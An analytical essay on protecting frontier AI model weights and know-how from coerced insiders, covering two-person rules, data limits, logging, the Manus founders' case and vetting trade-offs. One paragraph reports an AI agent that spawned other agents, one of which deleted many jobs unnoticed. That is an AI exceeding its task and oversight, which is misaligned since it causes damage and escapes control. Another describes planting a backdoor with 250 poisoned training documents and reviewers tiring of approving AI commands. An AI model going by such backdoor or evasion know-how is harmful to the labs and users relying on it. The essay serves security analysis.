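The calculations also assume that the second person pays attention. In February, Anthropic reported that staff who reviewed commands from its AI coding tool had become less careful, probably because almost every command they saw was harmless. Repeatedly approving a colleague's routine requests is a similar task. The rule works best if such requests are rare enough for the second person to check each one properly.

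Nobody knows the real figure behind the assumed 1%, and it can't be estimated from court records. The total risk also depends on the period the 1% covers. If it is 1% per person per year, the combined risk from five people without a two-person rule is 22% over five years.

### Data limits, logs and travel

Limits on outgoing data work because model weights are so large. A hypothetical two-terabyte model would take 27 minutes to leave a data centre at ten gigabits a second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits a second. Anthropic uses such limits to make a large theft slower and easier to notice, and it also blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its perimeter.

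The delay that data limits cause also gives a coerced employee time to change her mind and tell somebody. But the limits do almost nothing to protect know-how.

Logging doesn't stop a theft by itself. Anthropic collects its security logs in one place and uses software to look for unusual activity, which may catch a theft in progress. Logs also deter thieves, though they deter coerced ones least. After a theft, the lab can use a good log to work out what was taken and to clear an innocent employee.

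An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic learned of these agents only because of the deletion. It thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a record. If an employee under state pressure had been behind the deletion, the missing log would also have made it hard for investigators to tell malice from a mistake.

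Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to have AI search them for concerning behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". The two kinds of insider are hard to separate in practice, because when an engineer works through AI agents, a log of her own typing would miss much of what she does.

When employees travel, companies with sensitive work often lend them a laptop and phone that hold no work files or passwords, suspend their access to important systems until they return, and then wipe the devices. An engineer visiting her parents in Nanjing then has no work files or passwords on her devices for the police to find, and she can't log in for them even if she agrees to. She could still be pressed to reveal what she remembers, so this protects weights far better than know-how. The rule works best if it applies to every traveller, including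 an American on holiday in Italy, because then no traveller has to explain why it applies to them.

Two of the ten security controls on Anthropic's published list would help when an employee travels, though the list doesn't mention travel. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems that hold weights, and sensitive resources reject operations from outside approved network locations even if the password is right.

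### A safe way to report pressure

A coerced employee is often the lab's best source of warning, but like the engineer in the London example, she may lose her access and perhaps her job if she reports the pressure. The consequences can be worse for someone on a temporary American work visa. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the US government has proposed ending the 60-day grace period that lets foreign workers stay after losing a job. Without that period, an engineer who reported pressure from Beijing and then lost her job could have to return to China almost immediately.

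A lab has to decide how it will respond to reports of state pressure before any employee makes one. A workable promise would be that the employee temporarily loses access to the weights but keeps her pay and position, and that the lab finds her a lawyer who knows both immigration law and the law of the state pressuring her. Only a handful of people should know about the report, since her relatives may suffer if it gets out. The lab should also agree with her, as far as the law allows, when to tell the authorities.

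Suspending an employee's access protects the weights and lets her truthfully tell the official pressuring her that she can't reach them. But if she loses access the week after he calls, he may guess that she reported him. A lab can reduce this risk by routinely rotating access among staff, so that losing it doesn't suggest she made a report.

There is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. The GE Aviation engineer's help led to the conviction of a Chinese intelligence officer, but the engineer gave it only after the FBI had found out about his trip. Anthropic's ten controls don't include a reporting channel, although the list is mainly technical and the company may well have one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* has the nearest published suggestion, which is to offer counselling, ethics advisers and flexible working to staff in safety and security teams. These measures are meant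 to address the strain of the work, but an engineer might find it easier to tell a counsellor about a threat than to tell the head of security.

### An order to alter the model

If a state told an employee to alter a model instead of stealing it, limits on outgoing data would be useless, because nothing would need to leave. The change could also be very small. Banerjee and Aarne report that Anthropic researchers found 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The two-person rule therefore has to cover changes to training data and code as well as access to the finished weights. Logs that nobody can rewrite and records of where each batch of data came from help investigators trace a change afterwards. Tests of the finished model should reveal sabotage that makes it perform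 worse, but they may miss a backdoor, so the lab also has to monitor the model in use. Banerjee and Aarne consider all of these defences significantly underdeveloped. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could expose someone who swapped in an altered copy, but it wouldn't help if the approved copy was already compromised.

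### What labs say about insiders

Anthropic has published more than the other labs about the limits of its security. It applies its own standard, ASL-3, to its stronger models; RAND's similarly named scale is separate. Anthropic aims to protect these models' weights against most attackers, but not against "sophisticated insiders" or state programmes that specifically target it, including by "insider compromise".

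The second exclusion is broader than it sounds. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. An ordinary server engineer counts as sophisticated because of her job. If she has access to the weights and is under state pressure, she falls outside the standard both because of that access and because a state is involved. The two-person rule and the data limits still apply to her, but Anthropic doesn't promise that they would be enough.

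This also casts doubt on the estimate that labs have reached SL3, since RAND's definition of that level includes insiders. Either the estimate is too high or it covers only insiders with little access.

Six months later, in its August report, Anthropic again put sophisticated insiders and the most capable states out of scope, and said that no frontier developer could currently stop them, according to ai.rud.is. It expected stopping them to get harder, because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as labs close off easier ways of getting at a model's abilities, such as training a copy on its answers. Anthropic also withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. Keeping the caveats from attackers is sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether the two-person rule has important exceptions.

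Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry than it follows itself. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August document, Anthropic wants theft of weights to add no significant risk of catastrophe "even if malicious insiders have high levels of access". Anthropic has kept to ASL-3 precautions, and the commentary's verdict on that is "No good." That is a fair judgement of the risk, but it is harder to say what Anthropic should have done by August if no competitor had met the stricter standard either.

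Anthropic comes closest to acknowledging coercion in the prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026. The company wrote that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there, and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they joined, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. The warning about pressure describes only a possibility, and companies list possible dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it is not evidence that anyone has pressed an Anthropic employee.

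The same article summarises the *Financial Times*' reporting on security at the labs' offices. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, installed turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separated its private meeting rooms from its public ones. Meta bars other staff from the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch its own staff, and told the newspaper that it vets people strictly and monitors for insider risk.

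Walls and turnstiles mostly protect conversations and whiteboards, where know-how leaks. They are a sensible defense against a hidden recorder like the one Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly planted at OpenAI, but they don't stop an engineer who can reach the weights from her desk. The former intelligence officers may help more, since they know what a recruitment approach looks like. None of these accounts gives the number of people who can copy a model's weights, the figure the arithmetic depends on most. They also don't cover whether the lab checks for shared obligations when it pairs people, or what happens to an employee who reports a threat.

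Pressure on staff could also come from the American government. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", as Rahman reports. The government approved 219 people for H-1B skilled-worker visas at Anthropic between the fiscal years 2021 and 2026. An official who can end an employee's right to live in California can use that power to pressure them, and the lab can't move its US-based staff out of the official's reach.

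## Whether a multinational lab can stay independent of its staff's governments

A lab is independent of a government if it can, in practice, refuse that government's demands. This requires more than a legal right to refuse, because the lab must also be able to withstand the government's response.

Governments can reach a lab through its headquarters, its offices or its people. The state where a lab has its headquarters can usually fine the company, block its sale or order it to withdraw a product. A state where it has only an office can send police into the building and apply local law to whoever works there. A state where it has neither may still be able to pressure employees who are its citizens, have family there or travel there. A company can move its headquarters and close an office within months, but a government could still pressure employees whose families live in its territory.

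The AI start-up Manus is the best test so far. It moved its headquarters out of China, closed its operations there and sold itself to an American company. The Chinese government undid the sale, and for months it reportedly stopped two of its founders from leaving China.

### Manus leaves China

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer. The agent runs on other companies' models, so what followed put no frontier lab's weights at risk.

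Xiao Hong founded Manus's Beijing business in April 2022, and a sister firm followed in 2023 under a parent registered in Hong Kong, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the technology site TMTPost. Videos of Manus's AI agent spread widely in March 2025. The American investment firm Benchmark invested $75 million the next month, and Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*. The move took place that summer and included Manus's core employees, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

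American rules may have driven Manus's move to Singapore as much as Chinese ones. *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) points out that the United States largely bars investment in Chinese AI, and that the Treasury Department was reportedly looking into Benchmark's stake. A Singaporean company might also have found it easier to get Nvidia's best chips.

In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion. It promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). These changes would have formally ended Manus's last corporate ties to China.

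Chinese officials didn't accept that. On 8 January 2026 a commerce ministry spokesman said that companies doing business abroad had to follow Chinese law (Xinhua, *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus*, 2026). The ministry announced a review under the rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. It had already begun examining whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. On that theory, relocating the engineers who understand a technology can count as exporting it.

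### The founders and the sale

In March 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The *Financial Times* attributed this to three people with knowledge of the matter, and most other coverage relies on its report. They could still travel within the country, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

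Chinese officials had no power to detain anyone in Singapore, so the exit ban worked only because the founders came when called.

In a one-sentence order on 27 April, the planning agency prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). O'Melveny says this was the first time China had used its 2021 rules on foreign investment and national security to undo a completed deal. The order referred to the Manus "project" and didn't name a legal entity, which the firm reads as a sign that officials were looking past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. Officials probably chose the investment rules because export controls would not have let them reverse a change of owner.

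Meta maintained that the purchase had complied fully with the law, but it gave in. Unwinding the deal was awkward because Manus's employees had already joined Meta's AI team and earlier investors had been paid, Gordon reports. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August, Manus said it would become independent again and delete some users' data as part of the separation, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026).

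That same week the *Financial Times* reported that China planned to lift the founders' travel ban. According to a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, Xiao had told staff he would soon be back in Singapore, and regulators had assured Manus that they would not interfere in its business once it had separated from Meta. On 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again, with its founders still in charge. *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that the authorities had lifted the ban on Xiao by 8 October. That day Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million from the Chinese private equity firm Boyu Capital, Tencent and others. Deutscher gives the expected valuation as $4 billion, about twice Meta's price.

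So the Chinese government got what it wanted from a company with a Singaporean headquarters and an American owner. It is unclear how much the exit ban contributed. The timing suggests that officials used the founders as leverage, since they barred them from leaving before the order and reportedly planned to let them go as the separation neared completion. But China often stops people from leaving during an investigation, as Gordon notes, and Meta had its own reasons to comply. Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, even though China blocks its apps. A company with no Chinese revenue might have kept Manus and left the founders to negotiate for themselves.

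The Manus case also differs from the secret copying of a model that worries security teams. Officials wanted a sale undone, and a sale is public and needs the founders' cooperation. Secret copying needs only someone with access, and a state could pressure that person without a company announcement or press report. Manus shows that a state can keep power over people after their employer has moved away, but not that it can make them steal a model.

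Gordon expects some Chinese founders to set up abroad from the beginning. This would weaken the argument that their technology is Chinese, but Chinese officials would still have leverage over any founder who visits China.

### Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and belongs to an American company, Alphabet. British law applies to its London staff and offices, and American law applies to its parent. If the two governments made conflicting demands, the US government would probably prevail, because Alphabet controls DeepMind's money and computers. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

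The June 2026 directive against Anthropic shows that American control could extend to a lab's staff abroad. If the Commerce Department had sent Google the same order about a DeepMind model, the order would have locked out much of the London staff who built the model. This is an inference from the wording of Anthropic's order, since nobody has sent Google one like it.

Government testing could cause a less visible conflict. Britain's AI Security Institute examines some models before their release. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it is unresolved whether the Trump administration's unpublished framework for AI models stops labs from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, DeepMind, which is based in London, might need American permission to show a model to British officials.

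Safe Superintelligence called itself an American company at its launch, so the United States can make demands on it through its headquarters. Israel can do so through the company's Tel Aviv office and any staff who owe reserve duty. *The Wall Street Journal* put the company's staff at about 20 in March 2025. At that size, losing three engineers to a call-up would disrupt it far more than it would Google. The lab could move work to California during a war, but an Israeli reservist who moved too might still be called up. This too is an inference from where the company and its people are. No public case shows Britain or Israel using employees to press either lab.

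### The loyalty checks at the United Nations

International organisations have employed people with divided obligations for much longer than AI labs have, and they have rules for managing those obligations. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids the Secretary-General and staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and commits every member state not to try to influence them.

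The United States strained this promise within a few years. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury questioned Americans on the UN staff about Communist links. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed staff who had done so. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to. The FBI investigated the more senior ones. From that June, a loyalty board decided whether there was reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty to the American government, even though UN staff must not take instructions from that government.

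The board's findings were formally only advice to the Secretary-General, but he ran an organisation headquartered in New York, and the United States paid about a third of its budget.

Staff challenged their dismissals before the UN's Administrative Tribunal, an independent body that heard employment disputes. In 1953 it ruled on 21 cases and found for 11 of the employees. It called for four of them to be reinstated, but the new Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, refused, so it awarded them compensation too, as it had the others. The United States then argued that the General Assembly could decline to pay. In July 1954 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly had no right to refuse, and the Assembly paid.

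A similar dispute arose at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Several American employees refused to cooperate with the loyalty board, and the director-general, also an American, declined to renew their contracts. In 1955 the International Labour Organization's tribunal ruled in the employees' favour. UNESCO argued that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction, but the International Court upheld the tribunal's jurisdiction in 1956.

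American courts took much longer. In 1984 a federal appeals court in Boston held that the loyalty check violated the free speech rights of a doctor who had applied to work for the World Health Organization. Two years later a federal court in Pennsylvania declared Truman's order unconstitutional, 33 years after it took effect.

The tribunals secured compensation for 11 people against the wishes of the most powerful member state. But they protected income better than jobs, and they could do nothing for people whom the checks had deterred from applying to work there.

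The Soviet Union lent its citizens to the UN on short contracts, so their careers still depended on Moscow. When one of them, Vladimir Yakimetz, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983, the UN let his contract lapse. The UN Administrative Tribunal rejected his complaint, and the International Court of Justice found no legal error in the tribunal's judgment.

### Immunity and its limits

The UN's staff also have legal protections that no private employer can offer. Under a 1946 convention, they are immune from prosecution for what they say and do in their official work, and exempt from national service. An Israeli called up by the army can therefore rely on a treaty if they work for the UN, but not if they work for an AI lab. But states sometimes exclude their own citizens from these protections. When the United States joined the convention in 1970, it refused to exempt Americans from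 national service.

Dumitru Mazilu's case shows how little such protection helps someone already under the state's control. Mazilu, a Romanian, was writing a report on human rights and young people for a UN body in the 1980s. The Romanian government said he was too ill to do the work and wouldn't let him travel to Geneva to present it. In December 1989 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the convention protected him even against his own country. Romania's government fell about a week later. The revolution did more to free Mazilu than the court's opinion did, and there is little reason to think that a similar opinion would have got the Manus founders out of China sooner.

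### CERN's open work

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has almost the same rule on instructions. Its 1953 convention makes the staff's responsibilities "exclusively international" and binds member states to respect this. The convention also bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

CERN's requirement to publish its results probably protects its staff better than its rule against taking instructions from governments. A government that pressed a CERN physicist for results would mostly get what CERN would soon publish. A frontier lab could remove the motive for theft in the same way by releasing its weights, as DeepSeek does, though DeepSeek's owner reportedly held employees' passports anyway.

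Even CERN isn't independent of its member states as a group. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they ended CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia from 30 November 2024, which affected several hundred scientists at Russian institutes. They based the exclusion on institution, so a Russian physicist employed by a university outside Russia could stay. This was fairer than barring Russian citizens and better suited to the aim of cutting ties with the Russian state.

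Openness protects an organisation less if it has no treaty. Gordon recounts that in March 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS, on legal advice, briefly barred papers from Chinese companies under American sanctions. It reversed the decision after Chinese organisations called for a boycott. NeurIPS publishes its papers openly, but the people who run it still have to obey American law.

### Urenco's shared secrets

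Urenco, the uranium enrichment company, does classified work. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to supervise the centrifuge technology jointly and set common rules for classified information. Each government clears people for access, and the others recognise the clearance. A German engineer can therefore work with classified designs at a British site without Britain investigating her from scratch.

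The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and German energy firms own the rest. The three states never tried to make the company independent of them. Their treaty instead limits what any one of them can do alone, because all three governments must agree before the technology is shared with another country. A demand from one government therefore soon involves the other two.

The arrangement works only if people ask the joint committee to approve staff. In the 1970s, nobody asked it to approve Abdul Qadeer Khan, and he gained access to centrifuge secrets.

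When France adopted the same centrifuges, the four governments signed a further treaty in 2005. The French plant's operators run the machines as "black boxes", without access to the design. RAND's copy-resistant interfaces for model weights follow the same principle.

### What a private lab can copy

| Feature | Found at | Can a private lab copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on taking instructions from governments | UN, CERN | Yes, in contracts, but governments make no promise in return |
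| Outside tribunal for staff | UN | Largely, through binding arbitration |
| Published results | CERN | For research it can afford to give away |
| Use of a machine without access to its design | Urenco's technology in France | Yes |
| Exemption from national service | UN | No, it needs a treaty or national law |
| Immunity for official work | UN, CERN | No, it needs a treaty or national law |
| Clearances that several states recognise | Urenco | No, governments have to agree |

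A contract clause that bars staff from taking instructions from governments is easy to add, and it would give an employee something to cite when an official calls. It can't be expected to do more, because it doesn't bind the Chinese official in the London example. The clause would also need an exception for lawful orders, or an engineer might break her contract by obeying a court.

Outside arbitration deserves more attention. The UN's staff won their cases because judges independent of both the United States and the Secretary-General could review the reasons for a dismissal. A lab could let an outside arbitrator with a security clearance review any decision to remove someone's access because of foreign ties. The arbitrator couldn't overrule a government order, but could stop the lab from punishing an employee merely to please officials.

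A company can also promise in advance to challenge government orders in court. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Microsoft has published a commitment to European customers to sue if any government orders it to suspend their services. A lab could make the same promise about orders against its staff. The promise is most useful to a rich company with customers besides the government. RUSI observes that a firm the Pentagon has just declared a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse a further request. It thinks labs could resist pressure more easily if they shared one standard for access to their models, because each now negotiates alone. A shared standard on staff might help for the same reason.

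Full recognition of clearances requires governments to act, though they could start with something less than a treaty. American export rules already accept a British clearance as one way for a foreign employee in London to see controlled technology without a licence. Washington and London could agree to extend this to DeepMind's most sensitive work. A useful agreement with Beijing is much harder to imagine. Urenco's founders were allies who wanted the same technology, whereas states willing to threaten an engineer's family have little reason to promise not to.

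### The case for one accountable state

Some people think a lab shouldn't try to be independent of governments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligent AI would be too dangerous to leave to a private start-up. He expected the US government to take charge of its development, and preferred that it be controlled by a public chain of command with checks and balances rather than by a company's chief executive and board.

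There are good reasons for a lab to have one home state. A lab that could refuse every government would answer only to its owners, and nobody else could make it stop if it built something dangerous. A lab with one home state has a regulator, courts that can hear its complaints, and an intelligence service with a reason to protect it. A lab spread over several countries might use one government's rules as an excuse for ignoring another's. Its staff may also be safer if one state considers itself responsible for protecting them.

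But the argument depends on the state being accountable in practice. The United States has elections and independent courts, yet its loyalty checks on UN staff lasted 33 years. The framework Conner describes is unpublished, and the June directive gave Anthropic no details of the security concern behind it. Foreign employees and customers can't vote in American elections, so they depend on the courts, which can take years to rule.

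Choosing one home state also doesn't stop other states from pressuring a lab's staff. An engineer at an entirely American lab may still have parents in Nanjing, and the Chinese government could use them to pressure her. If anything, closer ties between the lab and the American military would give China more reason to do so.

The case for answering to one accountable state is strongest for published laws and orders that a court can review. It is weak for quiet requests to dismiss someone or describe a colleague's work, because voters and judges never learn of them. A lab can accept its home state's authority and still insist on written orders, tell affected employees whatever the law allows, and challenge orders it believes are unlawful. Most of this needs no treaty, but the lab needs enough money and customers to survive the government's displeasure while a court decides.

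## Exclusion, vetting or clearance: the proposals and their costs

Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest in October 2026 revived an old argument about whether American labs should give foreigners access to their best technology. Some investors and politicians want to keep them out. Others would vet each employee in proportion to what that employee can access, and still others want government clearances and much more government control over the labs. Each approach would stop some spies, but the labs would also lose people who have done nothing wrong.

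### Barring foreign staff

Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, responded to the arrest by arguing that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire wrote that Silicon Valley had shown "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft", according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), which quotes *The Washington Post*. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had made a related complaint in March, when he wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

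Two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, want similar limits at the government's national laboratories and have introduced a bill, the GATE Act, to restrict access. In June 2026 they told the energy secretary that Chinese nationals' access to the laboratories was a "systemic exposure" to an adversary, according to IANS' *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). They cited China's National Intelligence Law and more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year. A count of visits doesn't show what the visitors could see, and the law's wording is weak evidence of how China uses it.

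A better argument for exclusion is that vetting can't detect a threat nobody has made yet. A ban doesn't require anyone to guess who would give in to such a threat, and it is easy to apply to a lab's own staff. Someone who thinks the theft of one model would be a disaster might accept hundreds of unfair exclusions to prevent it.

But a nationality rule misses many of the people it is meant to stop. A rule using the export-law definition of a foreign person wouldn't have covered Alfozan, because he was a permanent resident. He had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*). A citizens-only rule would have kept him out of OpenAI in 2025, but he had a citizenship interview in November 2026. Neither rule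 would have stopped Theodore Hall or Twitter's Ahmad Abouammo, who were both US citizens.

A lab can't adopt a citizens-only rule on its own, either. Federal law forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, refugees and most permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents during its export checks. A ban wide enough to cover people like Alfozan would probably need a government order.

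OpenAI has argued for nearly the opposite policy. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of its national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster route to citizenship for them. She said only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. With faster citizenship, these hires would sooner stop counting as foreign persons, but another state could still put pressure on their parents. The change could still help security, because an engineer who no longer depends on a visa has less to fear from reporting a threat.

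A nationality rule also doesn't limit how much employees can access. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An American employee could have done the same. After the arrest, researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) wanted tighter limits on what employees can access.

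Exclusion would also leave China with other ways of getting technology. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) described hacking as one tool among many, alongside buying data from brokers and intercepting it in transit. And if a ban pushed researchers out, they would take their knowledge with them, as Qian Xuesen did.

### Technology control plans and graded checks

Khawam and Schnabel set out the main alternative in a July 2026 Just Security article on vetting. They proposed that every lab with foreign staff in sensitive jobs adopt a technology control plan, as defence contractors and chipmakers have done for decades. Under the government's guidance, these plans should include management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-evaluation.

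A lab would have to adapt this approach. Most industries need only log who opened which file, but an AI model's answers can themselves be controlled information. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want labs to log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer.

The plan would scale each check to the damage that the person's access could do:

| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
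|---|---|
| Ordinary work, which covers most staff | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for weapons knowledge or hacking ability | A review of foreign contacts |
| Move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire and continuous checks, adapted from the government's clearance guidelines |

At the second level, the check would give contacts and conduct more weight than nationality. Just Security takes this approach from the American arms rules, which use much the same test of "substantive contacts" as the export rules for foreign offices. The arms rules count continuing business or financial ties as well as travel. A Chinese-born engineer with no remaining contacts in China might pass this check, while an American who part-owns a factory in Shenzhen might fail it.

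Alfozan's case is a good test of the idea. He worked part-time for a venture capital fund that invests in Middle Eastern technology, according to Dwoskin and colleagues. In September 2026 he said on a podcast that he and other Saudis in Silicon Valley had formed a group that advised Saudi organisations, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Slashdot. A review of his contacts could easily have found both. But the arms rules count only contacts with countries on a restricted list, and Saudi Arabia isn't on it, so a lab that copied the rule literally would have passed him. The clearance guidelines do consider influence from any country, but a mid-level engineer might never have needed that check, and plugging a recorder into a television doesn't require access to a model.

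Checking staff's foreign contacts is fairer than checking their nationality, but the burden will still fall mostly on immigrants, who know more people abroad. A lab can reduce that burden by using the results to decide what people work on rather than whether to employ them. For example, it could avoid pairing two people with ties to the same state under the two-person rule.

### California's screening law and the arms rules

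Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act makes it hard to check staff in secret. An employer who hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't be shared with the candidate.

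Lyons has a point, because a real spy who read the report would learn what the investigators knew. But an innocent person needs the report to correct a mistake, such as confusing a relative with an official of the same name. The requirement to offer a copy applies to reports by outside agencies, so a lab that investigates with its own staff has more freedom. This gives labs another reason to hire former intelligence officers.

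Just Security suggests two ways around the law. The government could keep the sensitive findings to itself when it helps with vetting under the presidential memorandum NSPM-11, or Congress could override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The limited override seems safer, since Congress could require an independent reviewer to see the evidence on the employee's behalf. Government help may also disappoint labs. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but that some executives call the help one-sided.

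Vetting can't give Chinese nationals access to weapons data, because the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for them however clean their record. Just Security accepts that labs would probably have to keep Chinese nationals out of some tests, such as those designed to draw out knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, but it would not keep them away from models generally. This would still exclude people by nationality, though only from a small number of jobs.

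### How many innocent people a check flags

Labs already vet people to some extent. CTech, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of new and existing staff. How useful vetting is depends on how rare spies are, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, of whom 4 are secretly working for a foreign state. A check catches 80% of such people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, it catches 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 spies and flags 0.05 × 1,996, or about 100, innocent people. Although the check sounds accurate, only about 3% of the people it flags are spies.

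A second check on everyone flagged would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about five innocent people would still be flagged, though the lab would now miss one or two of the four spies. In practice the mistakes would probably be related. If the first check flagged an engineer because of her parents in Nanjing, the second would find the same connection and could flag her again.

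The same method applies to a ban on foreigners. Suppose 800 of the staff are foreign and three of the four spies are among them. A foreign employee is then 4.5 times as likely to be a spy as an American one.

| Invented example | Spies found or removed | Innocent people affected | Spies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on all 2,000 staff | 3.2 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Second, unrelated check on those flagged | 2.6 | 5 | 1.4 |
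| Ban on all 800 foreign staff | 3 | 797 | 1 |

In this example, the ban removes about as many spies as a single check finds, but it affects eight times as many innocent people. Even if all four spies were foreign, the ban would remove 796 innocent people.

However, 80% is a generous estimate of the share of spies a check would catch. A state may coerce somebody long after the check, and a well-trained agent will have prepared for the check. If it caught only 20% of spies, it would find fewer than one of the four on average and still flag 100 innocent people. The ban's result wouldn't change, because it doesn't depend on detecting spies. The choice between a ban and a check therefore depends heavily on how good the check is, and no lab has published that.

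Checking fewer people makes the false alarms manageable. If only 50 people can copy the weights, the same check wrongly flags two or three of them, and a lab can properly investigate three people but not a hundred. That is a good reason to keep the strictest vetting for a small group, as Just Security proposes. However, the proportion of flagged people who are spies rises only if spies are more common in that group, as they would be if states target people with access.

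### Clearances and a larger state role

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known early case for government control of lab security in his 2024 essays, Situational Awareness. He wanted cleared staff, research inside secure government-style facilities, data centres cut off from outside networks, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He believed that only the government could do this, because it has the authority to impose intense vetting and threaten leakers with prison, and its agencies know how other states' spies work. He also cited an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority.

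Critics told him that such security would slow American labs down. He answered that a lab losing 10% of its speed might fall behind a competitor, but that the country would be better off if every lab accepted the delay. America would be further ahead, he argued, if it worked at 90% speed and kept its discoveries than if it worked at full speed and lost them all. His conclusion follows from those assumptions, but he chose both the 10% slowdown and the total loss for illustration. Nobody has measured the slowdown, and few labs lose everything they discover.

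Aschenbrenner also predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026 with no publicly known case, though a successful theft might never become public.

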